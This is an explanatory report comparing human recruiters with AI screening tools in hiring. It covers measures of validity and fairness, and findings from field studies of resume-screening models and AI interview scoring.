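# Human recruiters and AI screening tools compared: candidate quality, credentials and demographic groups

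## What is compared when a recruiter is set against an AI tool?

Screening is the early stage of hiring, when an employer rates or sorts applicants to decide who goes forward. Recruiters used to do this alone, mostly by reading résumés. Some employers now give part of the work to AI screening tools, which score, rank or select applicants using a statistical model or a general-purpose language model such as GPT or Gemini. Researchers have begun to compare recruiters with these tools by having both screen the same applicants.

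AI screening tools differ in their inputs and in what their makers built them to predict. A screener can do well by one standard and badly by another.

### Where screening falls

*Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) divides hiring into four stages: sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. Sourcing brings in applicants, screening narrows the pool, and selection determines who gets the offer. These stages can overlap. An applicant may now answer interview questions alone in front of a webcam, and if a score on those answers determines who gets to meet a person, the interview serves as screening. Online tests and games also serve as screening when their scores are used this way.

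Much of the appeal of automating at this stage comes from the number of applications. *Key findings*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Everyone who meets the basic requirements takes a personality assessment. Other employers told the ICO that they used software to score CVs, psychometric tests or transcribed interview answers, usually before the applicant had dealt with a person. The evidence comes from over 30 employers who volunteered to talk, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*, so it can show where employers use automation in hiring but not how common it is.

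Some of these employers also began with "kill questions", yes-or-no questions such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. These apply a fixed rule and estimate nothing about the applicant, so they are not AI screening tools. This distinction matters a good deal when counting users of AI tools.

### How many employers use such tools

The most direct recent figure on how many employers screen applicants with AI comes from Switzerland. *KI in Jobsuche und Recruiting* (AMOSA, 2026) reports a survey for the labour offices of a group of cantons, in which 3.6% of 663 employers said in late 2025 that they used AI to screen or preselect applicants. About 13% used it anywhere in recruiting, mainly to write job advertisements. Among employers with at least 250 staff, just under a quarter used it anywhere in recruiting. AMOSA drew its sample from the labour offices' contact lists and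 does not call it representative.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) repeats a far larger figure from the research literature, that over 90% of US employers rely on algorithms to screen or rank applicants. If "algorithm" means AI, that figure is hard to reconcile with official data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. It draws on a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%.

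Part of the spread comes from what a survey counts. In *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, Liu, Eaton and colleagues asked 233 mostly midsize and large organisations in 2023 about 31 tools, and only 38% used none. But the most popular tools were products, from firms such as LinkedIn, Workday and ADP, that do many things besides screening. Of the organisations that had a tool, 46% never used AI to score or rank anyone.

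The tools still matter to applicants. Large employers attract the most applications, so the share of applicants who are screened by such a tool is probably well above the share of employers who use one. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from one vendor, pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications to just 156 employers.

### Three kinds of tool

Developers train a screening model on an employer's own records. They label each past application with its outcome, such as an interview or an offer, and train the model to estimate that outcome from the information in the résumé. A new applicant's score estimates how likely the outcome is for someone with a résumé like theirs.

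An AI tool's assessment of candidates depends on which outcome its developers choose to predict. Mujtaba and Mahapatra give the example of tenure, the time a person will stay with the firm. If women have tended to leave sooner in the past, a model that predicts tenure may mark them down, even though tenure seems a reasonable proxy for a good hire. The records used to train a tool can also mislead. In 2017 Amazon abandoned a candidate-scoring tool that gave lower scores to women's résumés. Mujtaba and Mahapatra attribute the lower scores to the shortage of women in the training data. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that behaviour recorded on a job platform reflects more than qualification, since a person who never applied for a job may have been unsuited to it, uninterested in it or unaware of it.

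Some commercial tools score interviews or tests rather than résumés. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used interview scorer that analyzes only transcripts, not faces or voices. One model extracts features from the text of each answer, and a second turns them into competency scores from 0 to 5. The second model was trained on over 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three expert evaluators. The tool therefore predicts how experts would rate an answer, not how the candidate will perform at work.

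The pymetrics tool, which Bommasani and colleagues examined, instead scored applicants on how closely their play in online games resembled that of people already in the job. Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random profiles in its database. Whether those employees were good at the job depended on which ones the client had picked.

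Developers train a language model to predict text, not a hiring outcome. An employer or researcher turns it into a screener by writing instructions, supplying a job advertisement and a résumé, and asking for a score or a choice. The instructions set the hiring target, as the recorded outcome does in a trained screening model, but anyone can rewrite them quickly. According to Zhao and Wei, language models arrived in recruiting systems in 2023. Developers use them to extract requirements from job descriptions, reorder shortlists and write out reasons for a judgment, often alongside older search methods, hard filters and human review. An experiment that gives GPT a résumé and asks for a score therefore tests one possible component, which may not behave like the system an employer runs.

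The human side of the comparison also varies. Avery and colleagues hired four experienced evaluators from a recruitment firm, who assessed the same applicants as the tool and used the same scoring rubric. But the evaluators watched or listened to the recordings, while the tool worked from transcripts. Studies that use students or members of the public as raters are even further from ordinary hiring.

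### Three yardsticks

Studies judge a screener by its agreement with people, by its predictive validity (how well its scores forecast a later outcome, such as an offer, job performance or employment), or by whether it treats demographic groups equally. These measures can give very different results, as a made-up example shows. Suppose four women (W1 to W4) and four men (M1 to M4) apply for a job, and W1, W2, M1 and M2 would do it well. Four applicants can go forward.

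| Screener | Sends forward | Same decision as the recruiter | Good workers among the four | Women passed | Men passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | W1, M1, M2, M3 | – | 3 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Tool A | W1, M1, M2, M3 | 8 of 8 | 3 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Tool B | W1, W2, M1, M2 | 6 of 8 | 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Tool C | W3, W4, M3, M4 | 2 of 8 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Tool A agrees with the recruiter on every candidate, so it repeats the recruiter's one mistake, choosing M3 over W2. Tool B avoids that mistake and therefore agrees with the recruiter less. Tool C passes women and men at the same rate, but everyone it passes is a bad choice.

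Agreement with human judgments is evidence of quality only so far as those judgments are right. Zhao and Wei make the same point about recruitment research in general: recruiters can disagree with one another, the criteria may be vague, and human judgments may perpetuate past inequities. Agreement is still a popular measure because it requires only two sets of scores, which a researcher can have within days, whereas a test of predictive validity has to wait until the applicants' outcomes are known.

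The comparison also requires knowing what happened to the applicants, and the made-up case assumes more information than real employers have. An employer that rejects W2 never learns how she would have done in the job, a problem known as selective labels. Avery and colleagues got around part of it by looking up applicants on LinkedIn about a year later, regardless of their scores. The tool's interview scores were generally at least twice as predictive of later employment success as the recruiters' scores. This is a real advantage, but one of the measures was whether the applicant had a new job or role anywhere, which depends on another employer's judgment as well as on ability. A screener could predict that well and still be poor at predicting performance in the job it was screening for.

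### Weight, group gap and name effect

Two screeners can produce similar shortlists for different reasons, so researchers also study what affects the scores. A credential here is any qualification listed on a résumé, including a degree, a skill, a former employer or a referral. Its weight is how much a screener's score changes when that credential changes and the rest of the résumé stays the same. If adding a master's degree to an otherwise identical résumé raises a score from 70 to 76, the degree has a weight of six points with that screener. Researchers can rarely measure weights this directly from real applications, because people with master's degrees differ from other applicants in other ways that may explain a higher score (confounding).

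Assessing equal treatment requires two separate measures. A group gap is the difference between two demographic groups in average score or selection rate, whatever its cause. A name effect is the change in a decision when only the name on the application changes.

A screening tool that never receives names can still produce a group gap. If it gives heavy weight to years of experience in a trade that few women entered until recently, it might pass 40% of the men and 30% of the women. The group gap would be ten percentage points, but the name effect would be zero, because replacing "James" with "Emily" at the top of a résumé would change nothing. A name effect can also exist without a group gap. If a recruiter marks down every application with a woman's name on it, but the women who apply that year happen to have stronger credentials than the men, the two groups may advance at the same rate.

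A screening tool can recommend racial groups at different rates without seeing applicants' names. The pymetrics models scored game play and did not take names as input, so changing a name could not have changed a score. Bommasani and colleagues found that, among people who had reported their race, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. This gap may still be harmful, and the games may not measure anything the jobs require.

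### Reading the numbers

A percentage-point gap is one percentage subtracted from another. Mujtaba and Mahapatra give the example of an employer that hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%). The gap is 30 percentage points, but the hiring rate for Black applicants is 50 percent lower than the rate for white applicants, and a careless reader can easily confuse the two figures.

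Researchers usually measure the difference between two groups' average scores with Cohen's d, which divides that difference by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If women average 3.4 and men 3.2 on a scale where the standard deviation is 0.8, d is 0.25. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but a small d can still shift many places on a shortlist when only the top few applicants go forward.

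Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). When the four evaluators in the experiment by Avery and colleagues all rated the same 100 candidates, the correlation between them was 0.66. Correlation does not measure overall severity, so if one recruiter scores every applicant exactly one point lower than another does, their correlation is still 1.

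Cohen's kappa applies to decisions that fall into categories, such as pass and reject, and it discounts the agreement that two screeners would reach by luck. In the table above, the recruiter and Tool B make the same decision on 75% of applicants, but since each passes half of them, chance alone would give 50%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

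A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Fleiss' kappa covers three or more raters by averaging agreement over every pair.

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for sampling error, the chance differences between a sample and the population it was drawn from. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. A gap of five percentage points with an interval from one to nine is fair evidence that some gap exists, while the same gap with an interval from −2 to 12 is also consistent with no gap. The interval doesn't account for other errors, so a very large study can have a very narrow interval even if its applicants don't represent the group being studied.

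## Do résumé-screening algorithms choose better candidates than recruiters?

It is hard to tell from an employer's records whether an algorithm would have chosen better candidates than the recruiters did. When a recruiter rejects someone the algorithm would have picked, the records can't show how that person would have done in the job. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, which is known as selective labels.

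Suppose an algorithm picks 100 applicants from last year's files. Recruiters interviewed 40 of them, and the firm hired 12, or 30% of those interviewed. The success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 60 would have been hired after an interview, to 72%, if all of them would have been. Recruiters may have turned those 60 down for good reasons that aren't in the files, or for no good reason.

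Economists have two ways of filling in the missing outcomes. One is a random override, in which the employer tosses a coin for each applicant the algorithm approves and interviews those who win the toss, whatever a recruiter thinks of them. Recruiters would have interviewed some of these applicants anyway. Only the algorithm picked the rest, and the employer now finds out how they do.

The alternative relies on differences in strictness between recruiters. If an employer assigns applications to recruiters at random, they all get similar applicants, but some recruiters pass more people than others. Say a strict recruiter interviews 50 of 1,000 applicants and 5 get hired, while a lenient one interviews 80 of 1,000 and 7 get hired. The 30 extra interviews produced 2 extra hires, so borderline applicants succeed about 7% of the time. This assumes that the lenient recruiter would also have passed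 everyone the strict one did. The method needs only old records, not an experiment, but it can't measure the quality of applicants whom every recruiter would reject.

### Overriding recruiters at random

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, studied a random override at a large multinational company that was hiring software engineers in one location. Normally a recruiter read each résumé, and the candidates who passed had a phone interview and then several interviews with current employees. The company had no fixed number of places and made an offer to everyone who passed the interviews, so interviewing an extra candidate didn't reduce anyone else's chance of an offer.

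The company's engineers had trained a screening model on several hundred thousand past applications, covering four years. The model used education, former employers, job titles, listed skills and counts of the other words in the résumé. The engineers started with over a million variables and discarded most of them using standard statistical methods. They labelled an application a success if it had led to an offer and a failure otherwise, so a candidate whom a recruiter had rejected without an interview counted as a failure, just like one who had interviewed badly. This method was crude, and the model could easily have copied the recruiters' mistakes.

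Over about a year, the model scored about 40,000 applicants and flagged about 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. Half of the flagged applicants, chosen at random, were guaranteed an interview. Recruiters screened the other half as usual, along with everyone the model hadn't flagged. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

When recruiters decided on their own, they interviewed about half of the applicants the algorithm flagged. Guaranteeing flagged applicants an interview raised that to about 80%, and the remaining fifth had already withdrawn. So for every 100 flagged applicants, the guarantee led to about 30 interviews with people recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill divided the extra passes by the extra interviews and found that 37% of these candidates passed, or about 11 of the 30.

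Cowgill compared the candidates only the model chose with those both the model and the recruiters chose, which is a demanding benchmark. The model-only candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. They were also 12% less likely to show signs of a competing offer when negotiating pay. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Cowgill doesn't say whether the 14% is a percentage or percentage points, but he describes the rise in interviews from 50% to 80% as "+30%", which suggests points.

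Cowgill measured productivity as lines of code added and deleted per day. He concedes that a good programmer may write fewer lines, but colleagues reviewed every contribution and the company didn't reward volume. The result was similar whether he counted additions or deletions.

The gains came from candidates with unconventional résumés: people from non-elite colleges, people without a referral and people without previous work experience. When recruiters had rejected candidates the model picked, their most common reason was a lack of qualifications. The model also selected more women and members of racial minorities. It could help inexperienced applicants even if it counted inexperience against them, as long as recruiters penalized it more. Interviewers rated the model's picks no higher than the recruiters' on general aptitude, but higher on cultural fit and leadership. The latter result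 is surprising for a model based on word counts, since people usually expect human judgment to be strongest on those traits.

Cowgill estimates that a simple linear formula with a few variables could recover 70% to 90% of the algorithm's advantage, so most of the advantage did not depend on the million variables. The recruiters had the same résumés but gave the wrong weight to a few facts in them.

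Cowgill had recruiters rate the flagged applicants from 1 to 5. Their ratings predicted who would pass, but added nothing to the prediction once he took the model's ranking into account. This test is weaker than it looks, because the recruiters already knew that the algorithm had recommended these applicants when they rated them.

The experiment also didn't test fully replacing recruiters. The override could only grant interviews, and it covered only the 2% of applicants the model ranked highest. Cowgill didn't randomize rejections by the model, so the results don't cover employers that let it reject people. The 2020 paper is an unfinished draft, with blanks in place of the pass rates for the recruiters' own picks and only a heading for the section on which groups gained most. Cowgill's CV (2026) doesn't list the experiment under selected publications, papers under review or work in progress.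 The randomization still provides strong evidence, but the exact sizes of the effects are too uncertain to rely on.

### Why inconsistent recruiters leave better records

Surprisingly, a model trained on the results of recruiters' decisions can choose better candidates than the recruiters do. Cowgill's theory of when this can happen treats recruiters' inconsistency as an accidental experiment (also published separately in Cowgill (2019), *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*).

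In a hypothetical example, applicants in group A pass interviews 60% of the time and those in group B 30%, but recruiters are biased towards B. A recruiter must choose one applicant from either A or B. Mood, tiredness or which recruiter happens to be on duty sometimes tips the choice to A. The model is given only the number of offers each group received, and always picks from the group with more. The table shows the results of 100 such choices.

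| Times recruiters pick A | Offers to A | Offers to B | Model then picks | Pass rate under recruiters | Pass rate under model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | B | 30% | 30% |
| 20 | 12 | 24 | B | 36% | 30% |
| 40 | 24 | 18 | A | 42% | 60% |

The model copies recruiters' bias exactly when they are perfectly consistent. When they are slightly inconsistent, it does worse than they did because it screens out the group A candidates they used to let through by chance. Once recruiters pick group A more than a third of the time, the record shows that group's strength and the model overturns the bias.

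In general the tipping point is p_B / (p_A + p_B), where p_A and p_B are the two pass rates. If A passed 90% of the time and B 10%, recruiters would have to pick A only slightly more than one time in ten to exceed it. Biases against much stronger candidates are therefore the easiest for a model to correct. Even then, some bias remains in the model's estimates. In the bottom row, A has only a third more offers than B, though its members are twice as likely to pass.

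A model fits past records best when recruiters were consistent, which is also when people can learn the least from it. Developers who choose projects by how well a model fits past records will therefore tend to avoid those where a model could do the most to reduce bias.

The theory assumes that the inconsistency is random. If a recruiter's hunch reflects something true about the applicant that the data leave out, a model that ignores the hunch loses information. And if interviewers mark group A down severely enough, no amount of inconsistency at the résumé stage will help its members, because the recorded outcomes are themselves biased. Cowgill states that the largest gains in his experiment came from candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. But the draft's section on the role of noise is also empty, so the theory is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation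 of the result.

### Choosing applicants in order to learn about them

An employer could also interview some unfamiliar kinds of applicants on purpose rather than by accident. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built an algorithm that does this and compared it with recruiters and a more conventional algorithm. They used 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm from January 2016 to April 2019. The firm's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, yet only about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

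Li and colleagues note that many firms train a screening model once and don't update it, but the journal version of their paper gives no results for this approach. Both models they report started with the 2016 and 2017 applications, then processed the 39,947 later ones in rounds of 100 and were updated with new outcomes after each round. Unlike the engineers at the company Cowgill studied, Li and colleagues trained their models only on people the firm had interviewed, so that applicants rejected at the résumé stage wouldn't count as failures.

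The updating model ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model starts from the same kind of prediction and adds a bonus for being unusual:

score = predicted chance of hire + 1.96 × B

B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

x is the applicant's list of characteristics, x̄ is the average list in the training data, and V measures how much each characteristic varies in that data and how the characteristics vary together. An applicant gets a large bonus for differing from the average in ways the firm has rarely seen. The factor 1.96 makes the score roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval, so the model ranks applicants by how good they might plausibly be.

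Suppose the firm has interviewed 1,000 people, 50 of whom studied theatre, and its model considers only that characteristic. The model gives theatre graduates a 15% chance of being hired and everyone else 20%. The bonus is 0.27 for theatre graduates and 0.01 for everyone else, so theatre graduates lead by 0.42 to 0.21. If the firm interviews 400 more theatre graduates and the predictions don't change, the bonuses become 0.08 and 0.04. Theatre graduates then fall behind, with a total of 0.23 against 0.24. The bonus initially put them ahead because the firm knew little about them, and it shrank as the firm learned more.

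The main results for the later applications are below. Each method selects the same number of people.

| Selected by | Hired, if interviewed | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Updating model | 32% (estimate) | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% (estimate) | 24.3% | 38% |

About 13% of the applicants in this period were Black or Hispanic, and 34% were women.

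The demographic shares are simple counts, but the hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the firm never interviewed most of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues made these estimates by reweighting the applicants who were interviewed. If recruiters interviewed one in ten applicants with a certain kind of résumé, each of those interviewed counts ten times in the estimate for a model that would have chosen all such applicants. This works only if the applicants recruiters rejected would have done as well as similar ones they accepted. The estimates are also based on a fairly small number of people, since the firm interviewed only 2,275 applicants in the period and each model's estimate uses only those it would have chosen too.

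The assumption has some support. Recruiters at this firm never met the applicants and saw little that the data leave out. Li and colleagues also tested it by comparing strict recruiters, who pass only their favourites, with lenient ones. Strict recruiters did not have a larger share of their picks hired, as they should have if recruiters could spot hidden quality.

The models also did better among people the firm had interviewed, where no reweighting is necessary. Li and colleagues built a third model to imitate the recruiters' choices, then took the top half of interviewees by each model's ranking. The firm hired 16.7% of those whom only the updating model put in its top half, compared with 7.5% of those whom only the imitation model put there. The people recruiters were most eager to interview were, if anything, slightly less likely to be hired than the rest.

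The evidence from borderline applicants is much weaker. Among people whose interview depended on which recruiter they got, those in the top half of the updating model's scores had an estimated hiring rate of 8.5%, against 5.6% in the bottom half. For the exploring model, the rates were 8.5% and 6.3%. Somewhat smaller gaps than in the table are expected, because this comparison splits a borderline group in half and leaves out most of the applicants the models scored highest. But the standard errors range from 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points, so either difference could easily be due to chance. The threefold advantage in the table therefore depends on the reweighting, and the direction of that result is more certain than its size.

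Starting from the same data, the updating model cut the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The exploring model's estimated hiring rate was about five points lower. It wasn't programmed to increase diversity, but Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger exploration bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them and partly because of other features of their résumés. If those selected had turned out to be weaker, their share should have fallen over the 16 months, but it didn't.

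Li and colleagues first circulated the study as a working paper in 2020. An early report in HR Dive, a trade publication, quoted Li as saying that the ordinary kind of algorithm would improve hiring rates while "virtually eliminating" Black and Hispanic representation. The published share of 4.2% is less extreme, but it did fall below 2% when Li and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict offers instead of hires.

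Both main models had access to each applicant's race, ethnicity and gender, which could expose an employer in the United States to a claim of disparate treatment. When Li and colleagues removed this information from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of its picks fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the estimated hiring rate dropped only a little. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. The model had been giving Asian applicants smaller bonuses because they made up most of the pool. When Li and colleagues instead set a quota requiring the updating model's picks to match the make-up of the applicant pool, its hiring rate fell much further, to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They attribute this to the quota fixing the number of picks from each group for every 100 applicants, however strong or weak that batch was.

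These results are reconstructed from old records. The algorithms did not decide whom the firm interviewed, and the models could learn only from the candidates they picked whom recruiters had also chosen to interview. For example, if the exploring model would have picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it got only five outcomes. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned much during the period. They could show the benefit of exploring only in simulations where one group's quality rose sharply, a change the exploring model detected sooner.

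### What the results leave open

Both studies mainly measure a candidate's quality by whether the firm's interviewers approved of them and, in the study by Li and colleagues, whether they also took the job. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whom to interview, because interviews take up skilled employees' time and most don't lead to a hire. But if interviewers underrate a group, a model that predicts their verdicts will score well while passing over good workers in that group.

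There is little evidence on how well hires performed at work. Cowgill measured performance by lines of code. Li and colleagues had mid-year ratings for only 180 of the people the firm hired. Among these, the people recruiters had been most likely to choose were less likely to get a top rating. Higher scores from the models mostly went with better ratings and more promotions, though several of these links were too weak to distinguish from chance. This is at least some evidence against the idea that recruiters were passing over candidates who were easier to hire in order to get better workers.

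Each study also covers a single large firm that was filling technical or analytical jobs and had years of its own records to train a model on. A company that hires a dozen people a year couldn't build either model. Recruiters elsewhere may also be harder to outperform than those at the firm Li and colleagues studied, whose preferences barely predicted which interviewees would succeed.

These findings may not apply to language models, which came into recruiting after both sets of data were collected. Cowgill's explanation depends on a model having data on who passed at that firm, including people whom recruiters let through by accident. A general language model given only a job advertisement and a résumé lacks this information. It may weigh credentials more consistently than a tired recruiter does, but it cannot discover that the employer has been underrating people without referrals.

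Nobody appears to have published a completed field test that compares language models with recruiters on résumés and then tracks the candidates' real outcomes. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) notes that studies of these models have measured accuracy by agreement with human ratings or overlap with an employer's past hires. Both measures treat past human choices as correct. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares language models with a purpose-built hiring model. That comparison may help an employer choose between tools, but it doesn't show that either kind chooses better candidates than a recruiter.

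A randomized trial now under way, due to run until December 2027, should come closer to an answer. In *AI Integration in Hiring*, Ali and colleagues (2026) plan to assign 1,304 applicants at random to conventional review or to a process in which an AI tool assesses the CV first and recruiters make the final review. Half of the applicants in each branch will also be offered training in AI skills. The researchers will record interview scores and, for those hired, performance reviews after 3, 6 and 12 months. They don't say in the public registration whether the tool is a language model. Because recruiters make the final review, the trial will test whether AI helps recruiters, not whether it can replace them. With 326 applicants in each of the four groups, it can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in its main outcomes, and the comparison of job performance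 will include only the much smaller number who are hired.

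## Do AI tools judge interviews better than recruiters?

Software can now conduct interviews or judge them. A tool that scores recorded answers replaces the recruiter's judgment. A voice agent that phones applicants and asks the questions replaces the recruiter only as interviewer, and a person may still make every decision after the call.

Headlines tend to conflate holding interviews with deciding whom to hire. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* (2026) describes applicants as "screened by AI" in an experiment where software held the interviews and recruiters made the hiring decisions. The article explains this, but someone who reads only the title would get the wrong idea.

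Three field experiments cover different parts of the interview process. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, a commercial AI tool and recruiters judged the same recorded answers. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) compared interviews conducted by an AI voice agent with those conducted by recruiters. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), some recruiters received a report on an interview that software had conducted and scored.

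| Study | Who asked the questions | Who judged the answers | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery and colleagues | Nobody live, in the interviews scored | AI tool and recruiters, separately | Employment a year later |
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI or a recruiter | Recruiters | Offers, job starts, one-month retention |
| Aka and colleagues | AI | AI, in a report for some recruiters | Passing a final human interview |

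Only Avery and colleagues test whether a tool judges interviews better than recruiters do.

### The same answers, scored twice

Avery and colleagues advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in spring 2024, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator. They received 3,296 applications and randomly assigned 2,535 applicants to a recorded interview. Another 94 got a live interview on Zoom, and a control group of 667 only had to click a link to confirm their interest. Applicants in the recorded format answered five set questions on audio or video, with up to two minutes for each. One question was about a time they had to change course during an assignment.

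The tool and the recruiters both scored 1,019 of these interviews, rating each answer for communication and for one other quality, such as adaptability or composure. The tool's scores correlated with the recruiters' at 0.43, well below the 0.66 among the recruiters themselves.

Some of the disagreement was related to applicants' gender and race. Avery and colleagues classify applicants who were neither white nor Asian, mostly Black and Hispanic people, as underrepresented minorities in technology. The table shows the gaps between groups in standard deviations, measured within each job.

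| Group gap in average score | AI tool | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | +0.25 | −0.11 |
| Underrepresented minorities minus others | +0.19 | −0.14 |

The recruiters' gender gap is small enough that it could be chance (p = 0.078). The tool's gaps run the other way and are somewhat larger. The tool may have corrected a human bias or introduced its own, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

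Recruiters rated men 0.15 standard deviations higher than the tool did, according to Avery and colleagues' regression. Their text gives this figure as 0.34, but that is the difference between the recruiters' gender gap and the tool's, which also includes how much lower recruiters scored women than the tool did.

Recruiters also had more information than the transcripts the tool read. They might have reacted to an accent or a face, or noticed that someone spoke clearly, which matters in many jobs. Giving some recruiters only the transcripts would have helped separate these explanations. Differences between the applicants explain part of the gender gap too. When Avery and colleagues controlled for a standard set of applicant characteristics, the tool's gap in favour of women fell from 0.19 to 0.10 points on its five-point scale, while the racial gaps hardly changed.

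The effect on a shortlist is large. The next table compares the top quarter of candidates by each set of scores with everyone who completed a scored interview.

| | All scored candidates | Recruiters' top 25% | AI tool's top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 52% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% |

The tool's top 25% has about 15 percentage points more women and 7 points more underrepresented minorities than the recruiters' top 25%. In the tool's top 10%, the shares rise to 58% women and 42% underrepresented minorities, which Avery and colleagues compare with 37% and 30% in the recruiters' top 10%. Only the comparison at 25% is fair, because so many candidates tied on the recruiters' scores that the recruiters' top 10% and top 25% are the same list.

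### Who had a job a year later

Avery and colleagues looked for the candidates on LinkedIn a year later and found roughly 80% of them. The figures below show how many percentage points more likely each outcome was when a candidate's score was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | AI tool's score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 |
| In work, if unemployed when applying | +7.9 | +1.2 |
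| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 |

The recruiters' scores did not detectably predict employment or seniority, so the tool's scores were far more predictive of both. The tool's scores were also nearly twice as predictive of a new job or role. When Avery and colleagues put both scores into one regression for that outcome, the recruiters' scores added almost nothing to the tool's.

These results favour the tool, but less decisively than "twice as predictive" suggests. About 44% of candidates found a new job or role. That share rises to about 51% for candidates the tool scored one standard deviation above average, and to about 48% for those the recruiters scored that far above average. The tool's score explains 2% of the variation in who found one, and the recruiters' score explains 0.6%, so neither predicts an individual's outcome well. A separate commercial tool that scored only résumés predicted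 this outcome about as well as the recruiters did after the interviews.

In the regressions with both interview scores, the tool's lead is significant at the usual 5% level only for seniority. For the other two outcomes, it is significant only at the 10% level. Seniority is the least convincing of the three measures. Avery and colleagues hadn't registered it in advance, and it records the title a person holds, not a promotion, so someone who was already a manager when they applied counts as a success. With controls for experience, education, employment status and the job applied for, the tool's link with seniority is also no longer significant at the 5% level.

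Whether a candidate starts a new job with any employer is also a rough measure of quality, because a candidate who chooses to stay with a good employer counts as a failure. 30% of the candidates already worked full-time when they applied.

The tool's scores predicted whether candidates would get a new job or role about equally well for women and men, and for underrepresented minorities and others. This doesn't show that the tool was right to score women higher on average, because the scores could rank women correctly against each other and still be too high for all of them.

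### Why the recruiters' scores predicted less

Avery and colleagues identify three patterns in the recruiters' scores that might explain their weaker predictions.

Recruiters' scores varied most clearly with the time of day. Each recruiter scored about 250 interviews over 15 days in random order, so stronger candidates shouldn't have clustered at any particular hour. But scores started low in the late morning, rose around midday, levelled off in the afternoon and rose again in the evening. The tool's scores for the same interviews stayed flat across the hours when recruiters assessed them, so the candidates were evidently no better in the evening. As the day went on, recruiters' scores also became less accurate at predicting whether candidates would get a new job.

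The evidence for anchoring, the tendency to let a first impression influence later judgments, is less clear. The recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with about 0.5 for the tool. Adding the later answers steadily improved the tool's prediction of who would find a new job but barely changed the recruiters'. Both results fit anchoring on the first answer, but the recruiters' scores for the later answers were just as closely correlated with one another, as they would be if recruiters formed a general impression at any point in the interview. A strict recruiter who marks down all five answers would also raise these correlations. Shuffling the order of the answers would be a better test.

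Recruiters also bunched their ratings together. Nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 on the five-point scale, often on the same few values, while the tool's scores formed a smooth bell curve. Bunching is a practical problem even if it doesn't make the scores less predictive, because an employer with ten interview slots can't use the scores to choose among 100 tied candidates. Recruiters who used more of the scale seemed to predict better, but this is very weak evidence because there were only four recruiters.

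Inconsistency between recruiters probably isn't the whole explanation. Averaging the scores of many recruiters would cancel out their individual moods and quirks. A standard correction estimates what that would achieve by dividing the observed effect by the square root of the correlation between raters:

3.9 / √0.66 ≈ 4.8 percentage points

This is still below the tool's 7.2. On these estimates, most of the difference comes from errors that the recruiters share, but both figures are imprecise, so chance could account for some of it. The tool also has an advantage because two or three experts rated each interview in its training data. An employer who wanted better human judgments could start by having a second recruiter score each interview.

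### Most people never recorded an answer

The comparison covers only people who finished a recorded interview. Of those invited, 40% finished one, compared with 68% of those invited to a Zoom interview. In the control group, 85% clicked the link.

Strong applicants dropped out too. Among applicants whose résumé scores were in the top 10%, 44% completed a recorded interview, while 92% of the equivalent control group stayed in the process. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete the interview. An employer that introduces recorded interviews together with the scoring tool may therefore lose some women before the tool can rank them higher.

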